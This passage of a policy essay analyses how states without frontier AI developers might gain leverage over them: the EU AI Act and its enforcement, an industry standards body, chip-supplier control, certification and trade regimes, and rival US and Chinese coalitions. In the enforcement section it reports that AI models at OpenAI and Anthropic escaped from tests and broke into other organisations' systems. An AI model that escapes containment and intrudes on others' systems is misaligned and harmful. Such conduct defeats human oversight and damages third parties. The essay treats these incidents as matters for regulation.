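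China was promoting its own alternative. On the day of the lunch, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026). In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The two governments can still sign the same document when it commits them to little. After a summit in New Delhi that year, both supported a statement on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI that contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

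Work on the executives' proposal continued inside the United States. On 14 July Hassabis publicly suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

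Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially wanted the government involved. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This is good evidence for the worry about capture, because opposition from the heads of two other companies helped stop oversight that three leading developers had asked for.

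The companies now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, by early 2027 without government oversight. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, decide who is qualified to audit a developer, and turn the companies' earlier safety promises into detailed standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably not be assessed in the first round, and that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to new competitors.

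American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can discipline it. SAFA would have neither advantage. A company that disliked a SAFA standard could apparently leave, and Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have. SAFA could still be useful, because three of the best developers would test their models in comparable ways, and a legislature could later make those methods compulsory.

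Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord five days after the first report about SAFA. The accord has no penalties, which may explain why they accepted it after their chief executives opposed the earlier plan. The six companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and some of those auditors may start work before SAFA has decided what qualifications they need.

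## Can the EU's market make foreign developers follow its rules?

Unlike the White House Accord, the EU's AI Act has penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine foreign developers and order their models off its market. People who think a large market can make up for a lack of leading developers expect these powers to change how models work outside the EU as well as inside it.

### Bradford's five conditions

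Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, gave this kind of influence its name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. The effect is "de facto" when companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere because it suits them, and "de jure" when other governments write similar rules into their own law. Bradford gives five conditions:

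- The market is so large that foreign firms don't want to leave it.
- The government has the regulatory capacity to enforce its rules.
- It chooses to make strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Firms find it costly to split their product or conduct by region.

The main precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect in 2018 with fines large enough to worry company boards. Many multinational firms found it more efficient to adopt similar standards everywhere than to manage different privacy rules in different countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

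Frontier AI seems to meet two of the conditions fairly easily. The EU has about 450 million people, most of them in rich countries. In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Bradford says few companies can afford to abandon trade with Europe. European customers can't easily move away. A hospital in Lyon that wants to buy an AI model needs one that is legal in France. Most of the developers' laboratories, however, are already outside the EU.

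### What the AI Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document certain information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act adds duties for the most capable models, which could pose "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer must:

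- notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model
- test the model by trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack
- report serious incidents without undue delay

These reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

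A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

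A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

The EU's rules are stricter than American federal law, but they may not require much more than the most careful developers already do. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators check its safety work. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that much of what he described had been binding in the EU for a year, though he didn't mention Europe. The overlap is only partial, because Amodei also offered outside evaluators desks and badges inside the company, which Article 55, the source of most of the systemic-risk duties, doesn't require.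 But if a rule requires little that Anthropic doesn't already do, the company can easily follow it worldwide, and its practices will change little. The rule could change more at a company such as xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

### One version or two?

A company that stays in Europe can apply EU rules to all its customers or make a separate European version. Four yearly amounts affect its choice:

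- V, its profit from the EU before the cost of following EU rules
- G, the cost of applying EU rules worldwide, including any sales lost elsewhere
- L, the cost of complying in the EU only
- D, the cost of making and maintaining a separate version

The company then follows two rules:

stay in the EU if V > the smaller of G and L + D

if it stays, apply EU rules worldwide if G < L + D

Suppose V is €900 million, G is €300 million and L is €100 million. The result depends on D:

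| € million a year | Costly to split (D = 250) | Cheap to split (D = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules worldwide (G) | 300 | 300 |
| European version (L + D) | 350 | 150 |
| Cheaper choice | EU rules worldwide | European version |
| EU profit after that cost | 600 | 750 |

A large EU market can persuade a company to stay and comply, but it doesn't give the company a reason to treat customers in Kenya the same way. Even if the market were worth ten times as much, a company that could cheaply make a separate European version of its product would still do so. Anyone who expects the EU's market to protect people elsewhere therefore also has to show that AI products are costly to split into regional versions.

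That varies a lot between rules:

| EU rule | Can a company limit it to Europe? | Likely effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model and reduce its dangerous abilities | Only with extra safeguards for Europe or a second model | Large |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Hardly, if the same weights serve all customers | Large |
| Publish a summary of training material | No, since anyone can read it | Some |
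| Tell users they are talking to a machine | Yes, by changing the app | Small |
| Limit training on Europeans' personal data | Yes, by leaving those data out | Small |

The situation in the last row has already happened. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its Grok model after Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The agreement didn't protect Americans' posts, even though people in the EU and the US use the same model.

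Some recent changes could spread beyond the EU. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act. Anthropic says it will watermark text in a way readers won't notice, and plans to offer a tool to detect the marks. A researcher in Brazil can read OpenAI's summaries, but whether Brazilians also get watermarked text depends on what Anthropic finds cheaper or more useful.

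Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June is an extreme example of how hard it can be to treat groups of customers differently. But companies can sort customers by location much more easily than by nationality, and they have held products back from Europe for years.

### Launching late

A company can also delay its European launch while it works out how to comply or waits for regulators to clarify the rules. If customers don't make up for the lost time later:

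profit from a late launch = V × (1 − days of delay ÷ 365) − cost of complying after the delay

With V at €900 million, a delay of 71 days costs about €175 million. When splitting is expensive, the company would otherwise spend €300 million on compliance, so waiting saves money only if it reduces that cost below €125 million. When splitting is cheap, compliance costs only €150 million, so the delay would lose more than it could save.

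Anthropic took 71 days to bring the web version of Claude 3 Opus to the EU in 2024, when it was the best available model. Software developers in Europe could use it from the start. The delay is one of many in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
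| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model | One, for 71 days | None |

GovAI, a British research organisation, counts 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets together and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

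Companies delayed more products in the EU than in Britain, which is a smaller market with broadly similar data protection laws, so market size alone doesn't explain the delays. GovAI attributes the difference to stricter enforcement in the EU and to European regulators being slow to explain how the law applied to language models. Faster guidance might therefore have prevented some of the delays without weakening the rules.

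GovAI identified the causes from public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a dispute over the delayed EU launch of Google's AI Overviews, which put a written answer above the search results. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024 and soon planned to offer them in more than 100 countries, but not in the EU. Many European policymakers suspected American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being careful. Google brought AI Overviews to several EU countries in March 2025, which suggests it wanted the market and could meet the rules.

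A spokesman for the European consumer group BEUC told journalists that companies should make products comply with the law before launching them, rather than expect the law to accommodate them. That is a fair reply when a feature breaks the law, but it's less convincing when a company can't find out whether it does.

Delays to European releases became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. They seem to consider the European market worth the regulatory burden, at least for ordinary products.

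### A forecast from 2022

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) made the most detailed early forecast of the EU AI Act's influence. Published three months before the release of ChatGPT, while the Act was still a proposal, it tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would have both a de facto and a de jure effect.

They were most confident about the companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought these companies would often have to build in compliance early, which would make a second version for other markets expensive. Nobody can check this yet, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as education and migration now start in December 2027 rather than August 2026, and the duties for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028.

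Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions were more accurate for general-purpose models, which the original proposal hardly covered. They said lawmakers might add rules for these models, and that developers might make their models meet some EU requirements by default to help the companies building on them. Lawmakers did add rules, and most leading American developers signed at least part of the code. This is evidence of compliance in Europe but weaker evidence of a Brussels Effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, and California now requires such frameworks too. An outsider can't easily tell whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities mainly because of EU rules, California law or its own policy.

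The forecast also described a "Washington Effect" as unlikely because the United States probably wouldn't pass stricter laws than the EU. Congress hasn't passed such laws, but the June order affected customers worldwide without one. The forecast gave little weight to this kind of control by a developer's home government.

Evidence that other countries have copied the Act is mixed. When EU governments approved it in 2024, they said it could "set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article, calls that claim self-congratulatory. Bradford (2025) named Australia, Brazil, Canada and India among the countries working on AI laws. Brazil's Senate had passed a bill that, like the EU's, puts stricter duties on riskier systems. But Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025, and by the end of that year Australia and India had said they would rely mainly on existing laws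 for the time being.

South Korea has gone furthest, with an AI law that took effect in January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk ones. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the law gives a large developer much less reason to comply than the EU's does. The similarity doesn't prove that South Korea copied the EU, since two governments worried about the same uses of AI might write similar rules.

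Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU, as it had with earlier laws. However, China's rules on labels for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, 11 months before the EU's.

### The first four months of enforcement

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer, then test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require changes or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

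The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. A lawyer says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer or blocking a test "is finable on its own".

The power to remove a model probably matters more than the fine. Take the earlier company and suppose its worldwide turnover is €10 billion, so that the largest fine is €300 million. If it breaks the rules and the Commission catches it:

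expected cost with a fine only = chance of punishment × 300

expected cost with a fine and a year's exclusion = chance of punishment × (300 + 900)

When splitting is expensive, compliance costs €300 million, the same as the fine, so a fine alone would give the company a reason to comply only if punishment were certain. If the company also faced exclusion from the EU market, a 25% chance of punishment would be enough. But exclusion would also take the model away from Europeans who use it, which makes the threat less believable for a popular product.

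The Commission has moved fairly quickly but hasn't punished anyone:

- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.
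- On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests that summer and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
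- In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how their safety practices had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

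Slow enforcement isn't unusual for the EU. The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, within months of the law's main duties taking effect in 2023, but took two more years to impose a €120 million fine. Frontier models change much faster than social networks, so a developer may replace a model several times before a similar case ends. The AI Office also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to Commission guidance.

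Staffing is a clearer weakness. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission wants to add about 40 people to these teams in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. In a report that Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

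The industry's concentration helps here. If both teams worked only on the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, each developer would have eight officials watching it. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, similarly recommends that the office focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

In Bach and Newman's terms, the AI Office has strong legal powers and is much more coherent than the 27 national authorities that enforce the GDPR. It has less expertise than the companies it supervises, though a panel of 60 independent scientists supports it. The EU is still better placed than it was under the conglomerates directive, because the AI Office can test a model itself.

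### Pressure from Washington

American officials have tried to deter the EU from enforcing its digital rules. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in those rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the EU's law on dominant digital platforms for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. The Commission fined Google €890 million under that law in July. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "substantial" tariffs.

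Some of the pressure is on individuals. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the United States over what it called censorship.

World Commerce Review argues that Europe's readiness wasn't the only reason for the delay to the high-risk rules, citing a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies objected. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* is more broadly sceptical, noting that the EU is simplifying its digital rules and has begun to doubt that its platform law has made markets more competitive. If the EU softens its own rules, other countries have less reason to copy them.

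But the EU also had practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready, and European companies and some member governments also wanted more time. *Europe's regulatory double bind* accepts that the American pressure had support inside the EU, which makes it hard to measure how much of the delay was due to American influence.

The rules for frontier developers are a better test of whether Washington can dictate European AI law, because they mainly affect American companies. The package that postponed the high-risk rules left the frontier rules unchanged. The trade deal between the EU and the United States contained "absolutely no commitment on digital regulation", according to a Politico report that *The Washington Effect* quotes.

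The French research institute Ifri (2026) advises the EU to hold firm, arguing that any concession would damage its credibility and create instability. It also recommends that European companies identify where they are vulnerable to American leverage. This advice seems sensible, because a developer deciding whether to comply will consider both how likely the Commission is to act and how large the fine could be. American threats can therefore weaken the Act even if its text stays the same. Better evidence will come from whether the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and what it does if it finds violations.

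### Models that aren't for sale in Europe

A threat to close a market works only on a company that wants to sell there. Several times in 2026, the EU instead wanted models that it couldn't get.

After the June order, the Commission said that American export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), but it had no legal way to make Washington change the order. After Lutnick withdrew the order, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still waiting for Mythos 5.

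The Next Web reports that the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first approved partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Commission attributed the access to its "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had given ENISA its latest models earlier. It's unclear how much of the wait for Mythos was due to Anthropic and how much to the American government.

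Anthropic's choice explains why the EU had so little leverage. If Anthropic doesn't plan to sell a model in Europe, V is zero for that model, and losing the European market costs the company nothing. A ban would also have left ENISA without the tool it wanted for finding weaknesses in European systems. The rating agencies were in a weaker position in 2011 because they wanted European banks to keep using their ratings.

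The EU may have more leverage when a company sells a related model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once the AI Office had its new powers in August, it could perhaps have demanded access to the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos for testing. But the purpose would be to check whether Anthropic followed the Act, while ENISA wanted to use Mythos for defence.

GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. If Washington delays a model's European launch by six months, the developer loses six months of European sales whether or not it follows EU rules, so the Commission has less leverage over it.

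Chinese open-weight models create a similar problem, because their developers may earn very little in the EU. The AI Office can still ask these developers questions, but a fine would be much harder to collect from a company with no European business or assets.

The Act's largest gap may be models that a developer keeps for its own use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened during tests.

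The Commission has some good counterarguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test was no longer confined to a laboratory once the models had reached the internet, though lawmakers were probably thinking of planned trials rather than escapes.

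If this reading succeeds, it could produce an unusually strong Brussels Effect, because a company can't easily run its laboratory more safely for Europe than for everyone else. But Article 55 would apply most clearly to models that reach the EU market. A developer could use a more capable model internally for a year, perhaps to help build its successor, and offer Europeans only a weaker one. The Commission could ask about the stronger model, but its power to remove models from the market wouldn't help because that model wouldn't be on sale there.

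Europeans could still be harmed, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a server in Frankfurt even if nobody in Germany can buy it. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether the summer's break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

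## What else gives leverage to states without frontier developers?

Control of the suppliers that chipmakers depend on could give a state some leverage even if it has no frontier developer. These suppliers include companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. OpenAI needs chips even to train a model that it keeps for its own use, which the EU can't influence by threatening to close its market. States could also pool their markets, build a developer together, or join a club led by Washington or Beijing.

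### Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. Those processors also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

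*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains that when many countries depend on a few hubs, a government with legal power over a hub can cut others off, provided it has the laws and agencies to do so. The Dutch government could in theory let ASML sell and repair chipmaking machines only for factories whose chips go to developers that meet a safety standard. This would affect every model that needs new chips, including models that never go on sale.

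No government seems to have used a supplier in this way to win an AI safety rule. The clearest uses so far have served American export controls. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government, after American pressure, had not renewed ASML's licence in 2019 to ship one of its most advanced machines to a Chinese customer. ASML never delivered the machine. In 2023, again after American pressure, the Dutch government began to require licences for some older machines. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. A month later it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory from South Korean factories. These measures don't make any developer test a model, protect its weights or report an accident, though they may have slowed Chinese developers, which some people would count as a gain for safety.

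Supplier states have sometimes restricted exports for their own reasons. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which wanted to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria. Taiwan suspended the limits two days later to allow talks. So a supplier state can threaten to restrict exports without Washington's approval, at least against a country that can't do it much harm.

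Threatening the United States would be far riskier. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made at its San Diego factory, and American export rules can cover foreign products that rely on American technology. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for defence. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

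Any safety condition the Netherlands set would also have to pass through several sales to reach a developer. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to the cloud companies that serve developers. Refusing to sell new machines would take years to affect a developer, although refusing to maintain existing ones would work faster. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have much more leverage if they acted together, especially with other countries that buy a lot of AI.

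### Trading only with certified countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to combine control over supplies with access to many markets. Their plan has five steps:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license the training and release of models above about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
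3. The organisation checks whether each state has passed the necessary laws and can enforce them. It certifies states, not companies.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain or rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.
5. To keep its certificate, a state must enforce these bans.

Suppose Japan is certified and the United States isn't. A German carmaker that put an American chatbot in its cars couldn't sell them in Japan. That would give the carmaker a reason to choose another chatbot and the American developer a reason to ask Congress for the missing law. As with the American rule on foreign bank branches after BCCI, even a careful company would suffer if its home state supervised the industry badly.

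The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, in which each government hopes to leave the burden of punishing a rule-breaker to others. Under this step, a government that doesn't enforce the ban loses its own certificate, so governments enforce it by default.

The licences would also cover some models that developers never sell. A data centre couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. National regulators would inspect their own developers, which should make it harder for foreign governments to learn trade secrets. Smaller states could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

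The plan borrows from three systems. In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, but it can't ground a plane. Other governments enforce the standards. If a country's regulator falls short, for example, the American aviation authority can bar all of that country's airlines from the United States. Shipping has a similar system of standards and audits, and members apply some of the main rules even to ships from countries that haven't joined. The third system is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of those with weak ones.

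Trager and colleagues say these systems have worked fairly well. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though far more people were flying. The share of countries that complied with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But better aircraft may also explain the fall in accidents, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. The figures are better evidence that states will accept outside audits than that the audits prevent harm.

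International trade law probably wouldn't prevent the bans. It allows restrictions to protect safety or national security if they aren't arbitrary or a disguised way to favour domestic firms, and basing the bans on an international standard would help show that they meet these conditions. Enforcing the bans would be harder, because customs officers inspecting a car at a port can't easily tell which AI model wrote its software.

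The biggest difficulty is getting the United States and China to join. Trager and colleagues assume that states with advanced AI industries have already begun to regulate them. They also accept that the great powers share more interests in aviation and nuclear power than in AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the system. This seems plausible if the United States is one of them, but states without developers would find it harder to start the system alone.

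Take ten such states, each worth $1 billion a year to American developers, and suppose that meeting the standard would cost the United States $7 billion a year:

cost of refusing = number of states that enforce the ban × $1 billion

If all ten states take part, refusing costs the United States $10 billion, so it should comply. If four of them leave, refusing costs only $6 billion and the threat fails. Washington could therefore defeat the plan by offering four governments lower tariffs or early access to new models.

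A state that left would lose its certificate and its AI trade with the other members, but this would do it little harm if they had nothing it needed. It would also regain access to American models. The penalty would be much larger if the members included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan and refused to export chips or chipmaking machines to uncertified states. A group without a frontier developer would probably need those suppliers to keep its members from leaving. More than three years after the proposal, no group of states has founded the organisation.

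### Building a developer together

A group of states with its own frontier models would have less to fear from exclusion. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., November 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build such models together. These are countries with significant talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper, whose 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

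They argue that these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If a country relies on foreign models, the supplier's government may cut it off, but if it avoids them, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. The order against Anthropic seven months later made the danger of a cut-off much more credible. They think downloading open-weight models would help for now, but expect governments to stop the release of the most capable ones for security reasons.

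According to the blueprint, the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other six members of the G7 had the equivalent of 79,000 between them. The blueprint relied on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips.

Their cost projections extend past growth rates from 2025 to 2028:

largest training run = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

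largest computing cluster = $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

These costs are for one run and one cluster, and a leading developer may need several in a year. They also look too low. For 2026, the blueprint projects $1.1 billion for the largest training run, but it notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5 billion to $10 billion. It projects $5.7 billion for the largest cluster, but the Financial Times had reported in May 2025 that Oracle would buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for a single Texas data centre for OpenAI, due to be finished in 2026.

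Europe's plans are on a smaller scale. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, or a little over €4 billion each. The blueprint's projection for the leading cluster in 2027 is $10.8 billion. Several European sites could share one training run, but a single large site still has some advantage.

The bridge powers could probably afford much more. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce about $32 trillion a year. A $20.6 billion cluster would cost less than 0.1% of that, and one ten times as expensive about 0.6%. Their governments could raise the money if they considered it a matter of national security, but they would have to keep spending as the frontier moved. The paper suggests that new methods could reduce the cost and cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close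 to the frontier with less spending.

Talent may be easier to find. The blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left home long ago and have well-paid jobs in California, so it doesn't show how many would move. Citations are also a poor guide to who can manage a huge training run. The blueprint's hope is that good salaries and a commitment to responsible development would attract enough researchers.

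The plan's greatest weakness is its reliance on chips from American companies. Washington could refuse to license their export if it saw the project as a rival or a security risk. Dutch and South Korean membership might discourage this, because American chip companies need suppliers in both countries. Neither side could easily cut off the other without hurting itself, which might be enough to keep chip exports going.

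Multinational projects can also be slow. The blueprint names Airbus and the nuclear fusion project ITER among its precedents. Airbus, founded in 1970, took about three decades to catch up with Boeing. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. The blueprint calls for a small number of main sites and managers who can act without consulting every government, but each government would still want jobs and contracts in return for its money.

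Even a successful project might not make standards easier to spread. Washington and Beijing would have more reason to bargain with its members, who would have models to offer and a developer of their own to restrain. But a rule that requires agreement from every state with a frontier developer would then need one more party to agree. The project would help only if its members used their influence to make Washington and Beijing more willing to accept standards.

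### Joining Washington's club or Beijing's

Joining an existing group costs far less than building a frontier developer. Pax Silica is a group led by the US State Department that aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Ten more governments joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, bringing the total to 24. South Korea was a founding member, and Taiwan endorsed the principles separately, so the home governments of all three main chip suppliers support the initiative.

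Members promise to cooperate on supply chains, but the declaration isn't binding. In return, they hope for investment and easier trade. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) mentions more secure supplies and new opportunities for European business. The money on offer is modest so far. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department planned three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama.

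Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that many members also want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. The EU signed the declaration on 25 June, while Washington was still blocking foreign access to Fable 5. But signing doesn't seem to have given the EU faster access to Anthropic's best model, since its cybersecurity agency had to wait until September. Several participants in the discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan.

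Pax Silica doesn't appear to impose any safety duties. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed its separate AI declaration at the June summit. The declaration commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory that later demanded strict tests of American models would probably be reminded of this commitment.

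China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

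The World AI Cooperation Organisation's priorities are helping members build their AI abilities, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governing AI, according to 孙 and 周's report for China's state news agency, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

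In return, members give China political support for its claim to lead on AI governance. 孙 and 周 say membership doesn't affect cooperation with anyone else, so members don't have to choose sides. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the organisation was mostly about appearances. They also noted that China has helped other countries more through open-source models than through diplomacy. Countries can download these models without joining the organisation.

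*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says one aim of the agreement is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But 孙 and 周 report that membership will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. This wording leaves room for some rules, but it suggests that the organisation does not plan to restrain Chinese developers.

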